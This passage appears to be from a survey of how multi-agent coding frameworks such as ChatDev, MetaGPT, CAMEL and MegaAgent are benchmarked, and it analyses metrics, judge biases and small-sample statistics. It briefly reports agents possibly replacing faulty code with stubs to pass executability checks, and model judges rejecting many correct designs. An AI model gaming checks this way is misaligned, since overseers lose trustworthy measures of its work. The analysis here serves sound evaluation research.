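In an ablation, Qian and colleagues removed the role descriptions from all the agents' prompts, which lowered executability from 0.88 to 0.58 and quality from 0.395 to 0.221. From the dialogues, they concluded that the programmer agent falls back on command-line programs unless it is told to prefer graphical interfaces. A developer could put the same preference in a single agent's prompt.

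### What a placeholder check can detect

Searching for placeholders catches a real problem, because language models often outline a program and leave a function empty with a note to finish it later. In ChatDev's code reviews, unimplemented methods were the most common issue, at 34.85% of the discussions. The search also takes little compute, so it is practical to run on 1,200 programs.

A completeness check that searches for placeholder notes can't detect anything the model left out without a note. A snake game with no score display passes if the code never mentions a score, while one with a working display fails if it contains a single note about adding a high-score table. Among ChatDev's limitations, Qian and colleagues note that an information management system may return fixed values instead of looking them up in a database. Whether that counts as incomplete depends on what the check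 looks for. *Experiential Co-Learning of Software-Developing Agents* (2023), a later paper on similar agents, defines completeness as the percentage of programs without any "TODO" snippets, so a stub with a different label could count as incomplete under another definition but not this one.

ChatDev's own completeness score rises from 0.41 after the first version of the code to 0.625 after a phase devoted to filling in missing parts. It then falls to 0.575 after code review and 0.56 after testing, while executability rises from 0.74 to 0.88 over the same two phases. This is possibly because the agents sometimes fix an error by replacing the faulty code with a stub. If so, part of the gain in executability comes from making the programs less complete.

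Newer models score close to the maximum on completeness. In *ChatDev 2.0*, Yao, Lai and colleagues (2026) reran the original ChatDev on SRDD with GPT-4o and got a completeness score of 0.967, so only about one program in 30 still contained a placeholder. Executability was 0.838, slightly lower than the 0.88 in the 2023 paper. *UA-ChatDev* (2026), which adds uncertainty estimates to ChatDev's workflow, nevertheless presents a completeness of 0.818 as a large improvement over ChatDev's 0.560, the same figure Qian and colleagues obtained with GPT-3.5.

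### Why each paper ranks its own system first

Both papers measured MetaGPT and ChatDev, so their results can be set side by side.

| | MetaGPT, in its own paper | ChatDev, in MetaGPT's paper | MetaGPT, in ChatDev's paper | ChatDev, in its own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executability | 3.75 out of 4 | 2.25 out of 4 | 41% run | 88% run |
| Tokens per program | 31,255 | 19,292 | 29,279 | 22,949 |
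| Lines per program | 251 | 78 | 153 | 144 |
| Tokens per line | 124 | 249 | 191 | 159 |

The two papers report similar token counts for each system but different amounts of code, and in each paper its own system uses fewer tokens per line. In ChatDev's paper, the single-agent GPT-Engineer uses fewer than either, at 102 tokens per line, but its programs are short and mostly don't run.

This can happen without anyone cheating, because the two papers define "executability" differently. A game that starts but has broken rules counts fully in ChatDev's paper and gets only a 2 in MetaGPT's. The base model probably matters too, because ChatDev's paper tested MetaGPT on GPT-3.5, and MetaGPT also did worse with that model in its own paper's tests.

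Each team also chose measures close to the goals of its own workflow. ChatDev has one phase for filling in unfinished code and another for running the program and fixing errors, and its paper measures unfinished code and whether the program runs. MetaGPT writes documents that plan a project with many files, and its paper counts files and lines and rewards long programs. A team also knows how to set up its own system but usually runs a rival's with the default settings.

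### Turning requirements into tests

A more direct way to check completeness is to write down everything the program must do and test each item. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *E2EDev*, did this for 46 small web applications, with 244 requirements and 703 tests. They worked backwards from popular open-source projects:

1. GPT-4o adds a fixed identifier to each important button or field in the original project, so that a test can find the same element in a newly generated version.
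2. Agents read the code and draft the requirements, and people check these against what the application really does.
3. Another agent writes test scenarios for each requirement in a "given, when, then" format, and software testing experts revise them.
4. A further agent turns each scenario into a Python script that operates a web browser. Every script in the finished benchmark runs successfully on the original project.

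People had to revise about 20% of the requirements and nearly half of the test scenarios. The system under test then receives the full list of requirements, including the identifiers, and the scripts check the application it builds.

One project is a piano application that must play the matching sound file and highlight the key for 150 milliseconds when the user clicks a key. The test scenario starts with the piano on screen and clicks the white key labelled A. The next steps are meant to check that the sound plays and that the highlight appears and disappears. In the sample script, however, the step for the sound is the kind of stub that a placeholder check is meant to find. It contains only `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing, so a piano that makes no sound could pass the test.

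Liu and colleagues report both the share of tests passed and the share of requirements met, where a requirement counts only if all its tests pass. If an application has five requirements with three tests each and fails one test for every requirement, it passes 67% of the tests and meets none of the requirements. These are the results with GPT-4o, averaged over three runs:

| System | Requirements met | Tests passed | Turns or model calls per project |
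|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 46.0% | 60.9% | at most 3 |
| GPT-Engineer (single agent) | 50.8% | 66.6% | at most 3 |
| Self-Collaboration (team) | 46.8% | 61.2% | at most 3 |
| MapCoder (team) | 47.7% | 64.0% | 10.0 |
| ChatDev (team) | 42.7% | 58.9% | 15.7 |
| MetaGPT (team) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5 |

ChatDev took the most turns but scored about three points lower than a single GPT-4o prompt. That gap is small, as is GPT-Engineer's lead of about five points, or a dozen requirements, and the order of these systems changes with the base model. Still, these results don't show the large advantage over GPT-Engineer that ChatDev's own paper reports. They also show that the placeholder check is a poor measure of completeness. With the same base model, ChatDev's programs were 96.7% "complete" on SRDD but met 42.7% of the requirements here, although the tasks are different.

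Liu and colleagues had four experts examine 360 of the generated projects to find out what went wrong. ChatDev and the plain model most often left requirements out altogether. Liu and colleagues attribute ChatDev's omissions to its coding agent receiving general guidance from an executive agent rather than the detailed requirements analysis.

MetaGPT failed almost completely with all six base models. Its best result was 5.4% of requirements, with Claude Haiku 4.5. Liu and colleagues attributed 44% of its failures to inconsistent code, including missing files and syntax errors. In more than 43% of those cases, the engineer agent had ignored the architect's file structure. They found that the product manager agent kept rewriting or shortening the requirements when it should have repeated them.

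That last habit could badly lower scores on this benchmark, because if the product manager drops an identifier, the test can't find the button, even if the button works. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem on HumanEval, where MetaGPT with GPT-4o passed only about half the problems and nearly 30% of its outputs lacked the required function name. The benchmark also gives MetaGPT's product manager little useful work, because the requirements are already complete.

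So a score of zero is good evidence that MetaGPT, as Liu and colleagues ran it, can't be trusted with an exact specification, but much weaker evidence that its programs don't work. More generally, tests derived from one existing program tend to reward systems for imitating that program. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, calls for tests that accept several valid forms of solution. E2EDev's identifiers help by letting the tests run on any page layout, but they also make the specification much stricter than what a user would normally write.

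### Two comparisons from 2026

Chen and colleagues included both ChatDev and MetaGPT in the TraceDev evaluation. They had developed neither, so they had no obvious reason to favour one over the other. They used 125 use cases from two existing systems, one for tourism and one for education. A model wrote tests from each use case and its original code, and the researchers kept the 2,141 tests that the original code passed. Three developers also rated a sample of 20 use cases for executability, on the 1-to-4 scale that Hong and colleagues had used.

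| Base model and system | Tests passed: ChatDev | Tests passed: MetaGPT | Rating: ChatDev | Rating: MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, tourism | 23.4% | 18.7% | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, education | 24.7% | 12.9% | 2.46 | 2.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, tourism | 16.5% | 20.0% | 2.90 | 2.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, education | 16.8% | 16.0% | 2.60 | 2.03 |
| GPT-5-mini, a fifth of both | 7.1% | 25.5% | not rated | not rated |

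The developers rated ChatDev higher in all four settings, the reverse of what Hong and colleagues found on the same scale. They agreed closely with one another, so careless rating is an unlikely explanation. The test results are less consistent. ChatDev is ahead with Gemini, MetaGPT is far ahead with GPT-5-mini, and the two are close with DeepSeek. In the tourism system with DeepSeek, the developers preferred ChatDev although MetaGPT passed more tests. That may be because the ratings cover only ten use cases there, or because a program can run well and still get details wrong. The tests also have a weakness, because they rely on a model judge to decide whether the generated code contains the function in question before Chen and colleagues adapt the test to that code and run it.

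The second comparison includes MetaGPT but not ChatDev. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Large Multi-Modal Requirement Documents into Runnable Software Systems*, gave it documents with 50 to 200 scenarios each and asked for working copies of six web applications, including a question-and-answer site and a railway booking service. Each test operates the finished application through its interface and checks one required function. Every system compared used Gemini 3 Pro and ran three times.

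MetaGPT passed between 18.8% and 76.7% of the tests, depending on the web system, and averaged 49%. Kong and colleagues' own system averaged 85%, the coding tool Cursor 48%, Copilot 44% and OpenHands 33%. MetaGPT can build at least partly working web applications from a long list of requirements, so its score of zero on E2EDev looks more like a problem with identifiers, settings or software versions than a general inability.

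On 101 Android apps, the same MetaGPT setup fell to last place. Only 23% of its apps compiled, and it passed 3.2% of the tests overall, against 30.8% for Copilot. An Android app has to compile before any test can run, while a web system with one broken page can still pass the tests for its other pages. Differences in what the tools were given may also have contributed, since Kong and colleagues describe giving Cursor, Copilot and OpenHands a project template but mention only the requirement document for MetaGPT.

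## Scoring by a language model judge

E2EDev's scripts can test a piano application because someone first listed exactly what it must do. Many tasks given to agent teams have no such list and no answer key. For example, Li and colleagues had a language model invent the tasks in CAMEL's general dataset, ten for each pairing of 50 assistant roles with 50 user roles.

A model judge needs only the task and the result. In single-output scoring, it reads one result and gives it a mark, often against written criteria called a rubric. In pairwise judging, it reads two results for the same task and picks the better one or declares a draw. Marks make it easy to compare many systems, but they depend on how strictly the judge uses the scale. Pairwise verdicts avoid that problem but don't show how good either result is. For example, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare versions of a small model on 20 mathematics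 tasks. The 9 draws between two early versions were between equally bad solutions, while the 10 draws between two later versions were between equally good ones.

### CAMEL against a single answer

The main evidence that CAMEL's role-playing agents outperform one model comes from pairwise judging. The evaluation had five steps:

1. Li and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from the general dataset and 100 from a coding dataset.
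2. Two gpt-3.5-turbo agents worked on each task in conversation, for at most 40 messages.
3. GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed the conversation into one final solution.
4. For comparison, gpt-3.5-turbo answered the same task in a single call.
5. GPT-4 scored both solutions and decided which was better. On the general tasks people also voted, without knowing where each solution came from.

| Tasks | Judge | CAMEL wins | Single answer wins | Draw |
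|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | People (453 votes) | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| General | GPT-4 | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Coding | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that multi-agent cooperation is more effective than a single answer, but the two sides they compared differed in three ways. CAMEL used a conversation between two roles, could make dozens of model calls, and had GPT-4 write its final text. The single answer came from one call to gpt-3.5-turbo.

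The CAMEL paper gives two reasons for the summary step. GPT-4 could read more text at once, so a long conversation would fit, and a summary hides the dialogue format, which would have shown voters which solution was CAMEL's. Both are good reasons, but a model that condenses 40 messages can also correct a wrong step, settle a contradiction or add a missing explanation, and a stronger model will do this better.

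Blind voting doesn't remove this advantage. It stops people from favouring CAMEL because of its name, but they still compare text written by GPT-4 with text written by gpt-3.5-turbo. If GPT-4 made the solution clearer or more accurate, an honest voter should prefer it. The votes therefore show that the finished text was better, but not whether the conversation or the editing made it so.

The human votes do help with a different worry, that GPT-4 preferred its own writing. Leaving out draws, people chose CAMEL 88% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 76% of the time, so CAMEL's win on the general tasks doesn't depend on a biased judge. The code tasks have no such check. Li and colleagues left them out of the human vote because people find code hard to assess without running it, but GPT-4 also had to judge the code by reading it.

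One control would be to have GPT-4 rewrite the single gpt-3.5-turbo answer, with the same instructions and length limit as for CAMEL's conversations, so that the same model wrote both final solutions. Any remaining lead for CAMEL would come from the conversation or the extra calls. Another would be to have GPT-4 answer each task directly. If those answers were as good as CAMEL's final solutions, the conversation would have added little to what GPT-4 could do alone. With 200 tasks, either control would have needed only 200 more GPT-4 solutions and another round of judging.

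### Order, length and tone

A pairwise judge may favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven language model judges on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and counted how many verdicts changed. They then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. For example, if swapping the answers changes 12 verdicts in 100 and repeating the prompt changes 4, the order effect is 8 verdicts in 100.

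For the five judges from 2026, the order effect was at most 6 in 100. For the two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it was 21 in one case and 37 in the other. Some older open models are worse still. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, and 55.4% of pairs got a different winner when the answers changed places. For Gemma the figure was 78.8%. A judge that chose at random would reverse about half of its verdicts, so a much higher rate means the judge is choosing by position.

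This matters for the early framework papers, which used judges from 2023. The CAMEL paper labels CAMEL's solution "Model 1" and the single answer "Model 2" in GPT-4's comparison, and its main text doesn't mention swapping them. An order effect could therefore have raised or lowered how often GPT-4 preferred CAMEL's solution.

A preference for longer answers is harder to interpret, because they may contain more information. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a score 0.59 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5. The study's physician review is unfinished, so it isn't clear how much of this advantage the longer answers deserved.

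Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by padding answers with extra words. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored padded answers higher, while all five judges from 2026 scored them lower, even when the padded answer was the better one. In the medical study, newer judges may therefore have been rewarding extra content rather than extra words. A team of agents that drafts in many steps often produces more text than a single call, so the age of the judge could affect which system wins.

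Newer judges are still sensitive to tone. The accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 94–98% to 77–84% across the tests that added padding to an answer or rewrote it to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable, since an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear.

### Preference for the judge's own model family

A judge that puts its own model's answer first may be biased, or the answer may be the best. To separate the two, Ansari and colleagues keep the answer fixed and change the judge. If $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to the answer from model $j$, and there are $J$ judges, the bias on one question is

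$$D_j=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kj}-r_{jj}$$

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven judges place it at 3.5 on average, the bias is 1.5 positions.

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. This bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting how often each judge preferred its own answers would have given very different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also ranked them highly, so its bias was only 0.97. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answers in just 18.8% of comparisons, but still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

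Judges also favor output from related models. Awuni and colleagues never let a model judge its own output, but judges from all four model families still gave extra support, of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, to answers from their own family. Familiar wording may explain much of this. The judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and accounting for that predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

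Studies of agents find a similar pattern, although it doesn't always change which agent scores highest. In *GAUGE* (2026), which evaluates agents in conversations with simulated users, a Claude judge gave Claude agents higher scores than a GPT judge did, and the gap between the judges was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents on a 7-point scale. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. All four judges in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) favoured customer-service agents from their own model family, though GPT-5 did so the least. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong preference of this kind.

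If a team and a single agent use the same base model, a judge's preference for its own model family should help both sides about equally. CAMEL's evaluation lacked this safeguard because GPT-4 wrote one side's text and also judged the comparison.

### Approving code that fails

A judge that only reads a program can miss what happens when it runs. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), the most common reason a judge approved incorrect code was that it failed to detect wrong behaviour (37% of cases), such as a function lacking a check that the description explicitly asked for. *DevBench* (2026) compared a judge's scores with people's on 450 pieces of generated code. The scores differed by more than 2 points on 50 of them, and the judge's score was too high on 31 of those. In 12 cases the judge rewarded code that nobody had requested.

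A judge's high confidence is a weak safeguard against wrong verdicts. *More with Less* (2026) applied a stricter model check to 999 translated scientific programs and found 117 that had wrongly passed an earlier check. The largest group, 31 programs, contained placeholder implementations. The stricter judge's median confidence was 0.95, and only 57 of its verdicts fell below 0.8. Reviewing only the uncertain verdicts would save a lot of work but miss every confident mistake. The figure of 117 also depends on the stricter judge, itself a model, being right.

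Current judges can also be much too strict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. More elaborate instructions can make this worse. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models often rejected correct short programs even with a minimal prompt, and the problem became severe with longer prompts. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that judges can match human preferences on average, but that their decisions depend on the model, the task format and the prompt.

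A judge's errors are more dangerous to a comparison when they differ between systems, since a judge that is equally strict with all of them can still rank them correctly. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) had three models judge code changes by 35 coding agents on 250 software issues, and compared the verdicts with test results. The judges approved failed changes more often when they came from more capable agents, perhaps because a strong agent's mistakes look more plausible. The judges still ranked the agents roughly correctly, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. But in eight of 60 comparisons between an old and a new version, the judge's results indicated an improvement that the tests couldn't establish.

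A team with a reviewer agent could benefit in the same way. If the review makes broken code tidier without fixing it, a judge that only reads the code may raise the team's score, while a test would not.

### What the remedies achieve

The usual remedy for order effects is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and combine the verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues tested this on typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Averaging the two probabilities removes the order effect by design. It doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. With judges that only name a winner, the remedy also loses information. Awuni and colleagues count a pair as a tie when the two orders produce different winners. This rule would turn more than half of their pairs into ties, including some in which one answer was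 better.

Hiding the names of the models does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on a sample of questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The judges therefore seem to respond to the answers' style or content, even without the names. The rubric also made little difference, with a bias of 1.26 positions without it and 1.22 with it.

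Using several judges is more promising, but the result depends on which judges are used. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that gave every model family equal weight. In *CAREBench*, weighting the judges raised the panel's agreement with people only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

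Another approach is to measure a judge's error rates and use them to correct its scores. This can backfire if the error rates were measured on a different system. Suppose a judge approves 80% of an old system's working programs and 20% of its broken ones, and 47% of the system's programs overall. The true success rate is then $(0.47-0.20)/(0.80-0.20)=45\%$. A new system succeeds on 50% of tasks, but its broken programs look better, so the judge approves 30% of them. It still approves 80% of the working ones, which makes 55% overall. The old correction changes this 55% to 58%. The true improvement is 5 points, but it appears as 8 points in the uncorrected scores and 13 in the corrected ones.

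In Jiapeng Li's experiment, reusing the old version's error rates raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, although the size of the increase is uncertain. Li recommends checking a sample of current outputs from both systems instead. With 80 such tasks, adding the judge's verdicts to the test results narrowed the margin of error by only 5%, so the judge adds little to the tests when code can run.

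### MultiAgentBench's milestones and coordination scores

Judges can also score how a team works. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests teams in six settings: writing research proposals, building in Minecraft, diagnosing database faults, coding, bargaining and playing Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies. It divides each task into milestones, such as answering five key questions about a research proposal. During the run, a language model judges when the team has reached a milestone and records which agents contributed.

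The milestone score, which they call a key performance indicator (KPI), is the average share of milestones credited to each agent. For $N$ agents and $M$ milestones, where agent $j$ contributed to $n_j$ of them,

$$\text{KPI}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j$$

The KPI measures shared credit as much as progress. A single agent that reaches all five milestones scores 1. A team of five that reaches the same milestones scores 0.2 if each agent reaches one, but 1 if the detector credits all five with contributing to every milestone. Zhu and colleagues found that the KPI fell as they increased the team from one agent to seven, and attribute this to the difficulty of collaborating. But the formula alone could produce such a fall, because larger teams divide the same milestones among more agents.

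A model also scores the team out of five on communication and on planning, and the coordination score is the average of the two. A separate task score is assigned by a model using a rubric in the research and bargaining settings, and by fixed rules in the other four.

High coordination scores often didn't go with high task scores. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of five models, 75.00 out of 100, and the lowest task score, 0.21. In coding, the five models' task scores rose as their coordination scores fell, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (coordination 76.2, task 55.5) to GPT-4o mini (coordination 66.3, task 65.1). The same model came first on both measures only in bargaining and Werewolf. A coordination score can help describe how a team behaved, but a high one is poor evidence that the team did the task better.

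Zhu and colleagues compared the model judge's communication and planning scores with human scores in only one setting, Werewolf, using six annotators and 60 tasks. They report that the largest gap in average communication scores was 0.38 points, but their table shows a gap of 0.61 for GPT-4o mini, which averaged 3.61 from the annotators and 3.00 from the model judge. That gap is still fairly small on a five-point scale. The annotators didn't rate the milestone detector, so its decisions about who contributed what remain untested.

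### Agent-as-a-Judge on the DevAI tasks

A judge for software can do better if it can look through the files. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built such a judge in *Agent-as-a-Judge* and tested it on DevAI, their benchmark of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements. In one task, which is to make images with hidden text, the system must write the script in a named file, save images of a given resolution in a given folder, and create examples that hide the word "FUTURE". Each requirement depends on the one before it, so the benchmark can count a requirement whenever it is met or only when everything it depends on is also met.

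MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands attempted the tasks using GPT-4o. Three experts then separately judged every requirement and debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Their evaluation took 86.5 hours in total, while the agent judge took about two hours and cost about $31.

The agent judge maps the project's files, finds those relevant to a requirement, reads them and decides whether the requirement is met. Zhuge and colleagues also tried giving it a memory of its earlier verdicts, but removed the memory because one mistake led to others. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the experts' consensus when it had the files but no log of the run. The last row gives the score for a judge that rejects every requirement.

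| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, according to the experts | 22.1% | 44.8% | 42.9% |
| The same, counting dependencies | 6.6% | 29.0% | 28.7% |
| Agreement: plain model judge | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Agreement: agent judge | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Agreement: one expert, on average | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Agreement: reject everything | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |

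MetaGPT met so few requirements that rejecting everything would score 77.9%, and the plain judge scored only 84.2%. On OpenHands, the plain judge scored only about 3 points higher than rejecting everything would, while the agent judge scored 33 points higher and agreed with the consensus more often than the average expert did. Most of the agent judge's advantage came from looking at the right evidence. When judging OpenHands, it agreed with the experts 65.0% of the time without any help in finding files, 82.2% once it could map the project and read files, and 90.4% once it could also locate the relevant files.

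Even this judge could mislead readers about which system was better. When dependencies between requirements were taken into account, the experts found GPT-Pilot and OpenHands only about one requirement apart. The agent judge gave GPT-Pilot 39.9% and OpenHands 26.5%, scoring the first much too high and the second slightly too low. With a log of each run, it gave them 30.6% and 28.1%, close to the experts' result, but Zhuge and colleagues collected those logs by hand and warn that they are rarely available in practice.

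The judge also reads the project without running it, while other agent graders use the finished application in a browser or label the failed step in a trace. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) criticises DevAI for mainly checking whether programs run and produce the right output format, and for doing little to assess the engineering as a whole.

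Zhuge and colleagues ran a later version of MetaGPT, a data science agent called Data Interpreter, so MetaGPT's low score doesn't apply to the five-role software company that Hong and colleagues described in 2023. Data Interpreter saved an average of only 0.42 code files per task. Many DevAI requirements name the file or folder where the result must be, so a system that solves part of a problem without saving its code will fail them.

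## Comparisons that rest on one task or on reused numbers

Large benchmarks take time and money to run, so many papers also show their framework on a single, more ambitious task. Some save effort on the benchmarks by taking a competitor's score from an earlier paper (a reused baseline). The papers on the MegaAgent and DART frameworks test the same board game and print nearly the same benchmark table.

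### The Gobang test

*MegaAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five frameworks by having each write a game of Gobang that a person can play against the computer. In Gobang, two players take turns placing pieces on a grid, and the first to get five in a row wins. One of the five was the paper's own framework, MegaAgent, in which a boss agent splits up the task and recruits other agents, which can recruit more, and the groups work in parallel. The other four were AutoGen, MetaGPT, CAMEL and AgentVerse. AgentVerse, introduced in *AgentVerse* (2023), recruits a group of "experts" for each task and has an evaluator accept their result or send it back.

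MegaAgent's prompt tells the model it is Bob, the leader of a software club that wants a Gobang game with an AI opponent that starts from `main.py`. The full version in the appendix also explains how to recruit employees, warns that each one is lazy and does only what its instructions mention, and asks for detailed tasks that can't be divided further. The other systems got one sentence: "Develop a Gobang game with an AI".

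Each game then faced four yes/no criteria:

1. The program runs without errors.
2. The user can make a move.
3. The AI can make a move.
4. The game ends correctly when there are five pieces in a row.

*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, September 2026) reports results for the same task. DART assigns work partly by each agent's reputation, which it records on a blockchain.

| System | Criteria met | Agents | Seconds, MegaAgent paper | Seconds, DART paper | Cost, MegaAgent paper |
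|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 1 and 2 | 2 | 180 | 120 | $0.10 |
| MetaGPT | 1 and 2 | 6 | 480 | 480 | $0.61 |
| CAMEL | none | 2 | 1,830 | 1,168 | $0.76 |
| AgentVerse | none | 4 | 1,980 | 1,980 | $8.07 |
| MegaAgent | all four | 7 | 800 | 800 | $6.90 |
| DART | all four | 2 | not tested | 142 | not tested |

For these results, Wang and colleagues tried MetaGPT, CAMEL and AgentVerse three times each and AutoGen at least four times, according to their appendix. MegaAgent produced a working game on its first attempt, but they don't report how often it did so again. For the other frameworks, they mostly used each project's demo and changed only the task and the model. AgentVerse ran in a scenario made for writing a calculator, with the limit on rounds raised from three to ten. They used GPT-4o, or GPT-4 where GPT-4o wouldn't work, but don't specify which frameworks ran on GPT-4.

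The default settings may have mattered a great deal for MetaGPT. Wang and colleagues suggest that it failed partly because it had no tool for running and debugging its code. MetaGPT's 2023 paper describes a step that does this, so the test seems to have left out one of MetaGPT's most useful parts.

It is also unclear how one row combines several attempts. MetaGPT gets credit for running without errors, even though its faults included code that crashed and a program that played tic-tac-toe.

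The third criterion accepts any legal move, which can favour a simple opponent over a more ambitious one. In one attempt, AutoGen wrote an AI that searches possible future moves without discarding hopeless ones. This takes practically forever on a Gobang board, so the AI never moved. MegaAgent's prompt in the appendix specifies a "very strong AI", and although Wang and colleagues describe the one it wrote as naive, it passed because it moved. Another of AutoGen's programs contained a function for playing on a random empty square, but the code broke off before calling it.

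### What one success can show

A success rate estimated from very few attempts has a wide margin of error. If a system succeeds in all $n$ attempts, the lower end of the usual 95% interval is the success rate $p$ at which such a perfect record would have only a 2.5% chance:

$$p^n = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/n}$$

One success in one attempt gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 2.5% to 100%, so a system that fails 39 times out of 40 could produce that result by luck. Seven successes in seven attempts give an interval of 59% to 100%. Even a perfect score on a set as small as MetaGPT's seven software tasks would therefore be consistent with a system that fails four times in ten.

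Three failures in three attempts likewise give a wide interval for the success rate, from 0% to 71%, which overlaps with most of MegaAgent's. If MegaAgent and one of these rivals were equally good, and exactly one of their four attempts succeeded, the chance that the success was MegaAgent's would be one in four. If MegaAgent and all four rivals were equally good, the chance would be at most one in 14, because the rivals failed at least 13 times between them. This is some evidence that MegaAgent was better at this task as configured. A further run with parallel work switched off strengthens it slightly, because MegaAgent again met all four criteria, though it took 4,505 seconds.

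The criteria depend on one another, so meeting four of them isn't the same as four separate successes. A program that doesn't start fails all of them, and a game that waits forever for the AI to move can't reach its end.

More attempts would have been affordable. By Wang and colleagues' figures, one run of each of the five systems cost about $16 in total, so ten runs of each would have cost about $164. If MegaAgent had succeeded ten times and a rival had failed ten times, the intervals for their success rates would have been 69% to 100% and 0% to 31%, a clear difference.

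A hundred runs of MegaAgent on Gobang, a well-known game with short rules, would show how reliably it writes that program, but very little about whether it can write a different one, such as a booking system. Testing it on more tasks would reveal more about that than repeating the same one.

Even ten tasks can be informative if the difference is large. In a test of tool use, *AgentVerse*'s group of agents completed nine of ten tasks that each required at least two tools, while a single ReAct agent completed three. If the systems were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The result is still specific to those ten tasks, which AgentVerse's developers designed. It is also specific to that ReAct agent, which usually stopped before meeting every requirement.

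Wang and colleagues also ran a larger test, on the 180 validation tasks of TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips under constraints such as a budget. MegaAgent produced 18 plans that met every condition (10.0%), while GPT-4 Turbo, given the task directly, produced 8 (4.4%). This is much broader evidence than one Gobang game, but MegaAgent's experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the newer models may explain part of the lead.

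Kumal and colleagues also ran one experiment five times, simulating 150 rounds of tasks with a different random seed each time. DART's average success rate was 93.3%, compared with 89.1% for a version that assigned work only by matching skills. The standard deviation between runs was about 2 points, so this gap of about 4 points is unlikely to be chance, but DART's 1.7-point lead over a version without its check for abnormal behaviour could easily be. These results help show which parts of DART matter, but they don't compare it with any other framework.

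### A national policy from 590 agents

Wang and colleagues' second demonstration has no tests. They told MegaAgent that it was the leader of a pioneering nation and should develop the best detailed policy for each department. It created 590 agents, including ministers who drafted policies and "citizens" who commented on them, and finished in 2,991 seconds for $3.30.

The rivals again got a one-sentence prompt. AutoGen wrote an outline, CAMEL wrote plans, and AgentVerse's evaluator rejected the group's proposals for ten rounds. MetaGPT, whose workflow always leads to code, wrote a Python program for managing policies. MegaAgent used GPT-4o mini here to save money, while the rivals used GPT-4o or GPT-4, so a stronger base model can't explain its advantage. The difference in prompts could explain much of it, because MegaAgent was asked for ministers covering every aspect of the country and a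 separate file from each, and the rivals were not.

Five language models judged the output. Each model had to agree, disagree or stay neutral on whether each policy was "reasonable as a national policy".

| System | Policies judged | Judged reasonable, average of five judges |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 5 | 0.0 |
| CAMEL | 12 | 3.0 |
| AgentVerse | 13 | 2.2 |
| MegaAgent | 31 | 27.4 |

It is unclear what the judges read for AgentVerse, since Wang and colleagues list its output as "None" elsewhere. An excerpt from its run ends with a numbered list of suggestions from 13 experts, and these suggestions may be the 13 "policies". If so, the judges compared finished documents with one-paragraph contributions to a brainstorming session.

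To validate the judges, Wang and colleagues gave them 50 real policies from governments and the World Health Organization, along with 50 other texts, half conversations and half meeting summaries. The judges classified 89% correctly, which shows that they can tell a policy from a conversation or a meeting summary. The validation didn't test whether they can tell a good policy from a bad one. They accepted 87% of the real policies and 88% of MegaAgent's. It seems much more likely that the judges' criterion is too easy to meet than that GPT-4o mini writes policy about as well as a government department.

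Four of the five judges were OpenAI models, as was the model that wrote the policies, but this probably made little difference. The fifth judge, Claude 3.5, accepted 26 of the 31.

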